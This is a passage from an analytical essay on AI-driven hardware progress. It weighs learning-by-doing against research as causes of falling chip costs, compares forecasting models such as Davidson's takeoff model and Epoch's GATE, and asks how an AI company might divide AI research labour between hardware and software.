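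Nordhaus, in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, argues that this problem usually makes learning look stronger than it is. In an invented example, outside research cuts a product's cost by 20% a year, lower prices help cumulative production grow by 60% a year, and the manufacturers learn nothing from experience. An analyst who fits Wright's law to the data will still find a learning rate of 28%.

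The two causes also overlap inside the factory. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that the learning curve for chips comes from deliberate work to raise yields, not automatically from volume. AI labour could do some of that work, such as searching production records for the cause of a defect. Because it would need those records, production and research would each make the other more valuable.

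The explanations give different advice to someone deciding how to spend money on AI.

| Event | If research drives cost | If production drives cost |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort rises tenfold, production is unchanged | large level shift | no change |
| Growth in computing power sold rises from 2.5-fold to 4-fold a year | no direct change | improvement rises from 37% to 61% a year |
| Yearly sales stop growing | no direct change | improvement slows to 18% in the first year and 6% in the fifth |

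If production drives cost, AI labour lowers the cost of compute mainly by being useful enough to sell, because the revenue pays for more chips. In that case, investing in factories would lower the cost more than investing in AI chip designers. Even then, a one-off doubling of cumulative production relative to its old path would cut the cost once, by about 21%, and the cost would keep falling at a faster rate only if production grew faster. A long slump in chip sales would help economists tell the competing explanations apart, provided companies kept up their research spending.

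*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) suggests a third explanation. In its simulations, inventors combine existing ideas, and the rate of progress depends on how a technology's parts interact and how its performance changes with size. It depends less, perhaps much less, on research spending and talent. Chips would then have improved quickly because shrinking a transistor used to improve almost everything about it. More AI labour couldn't restore that advantage unless it led to a technology with a similarly favourable structure. The model rests on many simplifying assumptions, but it is a reason not to credit research with all of Moore's law.

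### Hardware research in forecasting models

The *Takeoff speeds report* sets out Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model, in which the amount of computation used for training largely determines which tasks AI can do. The model weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020 and is mainly used to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of all cognitive tasks to 100%. AI takes over research gradually in the model, and cheaper hardware speeds this up by making larger training runs affordable.

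Davidson left the cost of running AI out of the main measure of automation because compute already seemed cheap enough. On one common estimate, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power equivalent to a human brain. Davidson also warned that heavy demand could push chip prices back up and make the supply of chips the main limit on the number of AI workers. Rents for AI chips rose sharply in 2026.

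Epoch AI's GATE has an equation for hardware research much like the ideas production function, but it measures research input in dollars and doesn't separate human from AI labour. AI therefore improves hardware indirectly, because automation makes the economy richer and able to spend more on chip research. This approach avoids having to guess what share of research is automated, but it also means that a dollar buys no more research effort when AI labour becomes cheaper, unless the user changes the model's parameters. GATE may therefore understate the feedback loop that optimists care about most.

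GATE is more careful than most models about what slows hardware down. As hardware approaches a ceiling, its growth rate is multiplied by:

(log H_max − log H) / (log H_max − log H_0)

H_0 is hardware quality at the start and H_max is the highest possible level. H_max affects a forecast long before hardware reaches it. If H_max is 770 times H_0, progress equal to ten years of the old trend would use up nearly half of the possible doublings, and by then the yearly improvement would have fallen from 37% to about 18%.

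The model also assumes that adding computing power twice as fast more than doubles the cost, because suppliers of specialised equipment and materials can't keep up. In the model, failure and obsolescence reduce existing chips' contribution to the computing stock by about 30% each year. All these assumptions favour the sceptics, though users can change the settings.

Cunningham and colleagues describe how more capable AI could earn money that pays for more compute, but they leave this loop out of their main calibration, partly for simplicity and partly because they expect it to be slower than improvements in algorithms. Including it would require five more elasticities, such as how much output rises when AI becomes more capable, some of which have little evidence behind them. They also leave a separate hardware research sector to future work. Their finding that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining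 therefore applies to software with compute held fixed. Adding hardware could only strengthen the feedback, but they can't say by how much or how soon.

The forecast therefore depends largely on the choice of model. GATE will tend to show hardware responding slowly to AI, while the 2026 model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, with its r of 5 and no delay, will show hardware as the strongest part of the loop. Neither result is evidence about how chip research will respond to AI labour.

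### Spending AI labour on hardware or software

An AI company that can run a million AI researchers has to decide whether they should work on hardware or software. Hardware seems to offer higher returns, with an r of perhaps 2 to 4. For software, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research, and other estimates are lower. But software research produces gains sooner, because a better algorithm doesn't have to be manufactured.

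Another difference in GATE is that a software improvement makes every existing chip more productive, while a hardware improvement benefits only the chips that companies buy afterwards. Suppose a company spends a constant amount on chips and 30% of its computing power wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Doubling software efficiency would double its effective compute at once, but doubling the computing power that new chips provide for the same price would raise it by only 26% after one year and 59% after three.

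We can therefore estimate how large a hardware gain must be to match a software gain. The table compares the total extra compute from a 10% software improvement available today with the total from better chips that start arriving in two years. In the growing fleet, old chips stay in use.

| Period that matters to the company | Fleet of constant size | Fleet growing 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
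| Three years | 220% | 40% |
| Five years | 49% | 13% |

With a constant fleet and a three-year horizon, chips would have to become more than three times as good to match a 10% improvement in software. With a growing fleet and a five-year horizon, a 13% improvement in chips is enough, because most of the computing happens in the later years on chips the company hasn't bought yet. Rapid growth in chip sales therefore strongly favours hardware research, while a company that expects a slump should prefer software.

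In the table, an hour of compute in five years is worth as much as an hour today. A company in a close race, or one that expects software alone to transform AI within three years, would value early compute more and put nearly all its AI labour into software. OpenAI has been moving in that direction. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. AI companies also have reason to favour software because they keep the benefit of their own algorithms but share the benefit of a better Nvidia chip with Nvidia and its other customers.

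But software can't replace hardware indefinitely. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many past improvements in algorithms helped mainly at large scale. In an extreme version, better algorithms add nothing until there is enough compute to use them. AI labour spent only on software would then run into a shortage of compute, and chip research begun at that point would take years to relieve it.

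A company that expects such a shortage would have to start its hardware projects while software still looked like the better investment. It could begin with work that brings quick returns, such as writing faster kernels for the chips it already has. Work such as developing new kinds of memory or transistors could lower long-run costs the most, but it also takes the longest, and an AI company may not plan far enough ahead to fund it.
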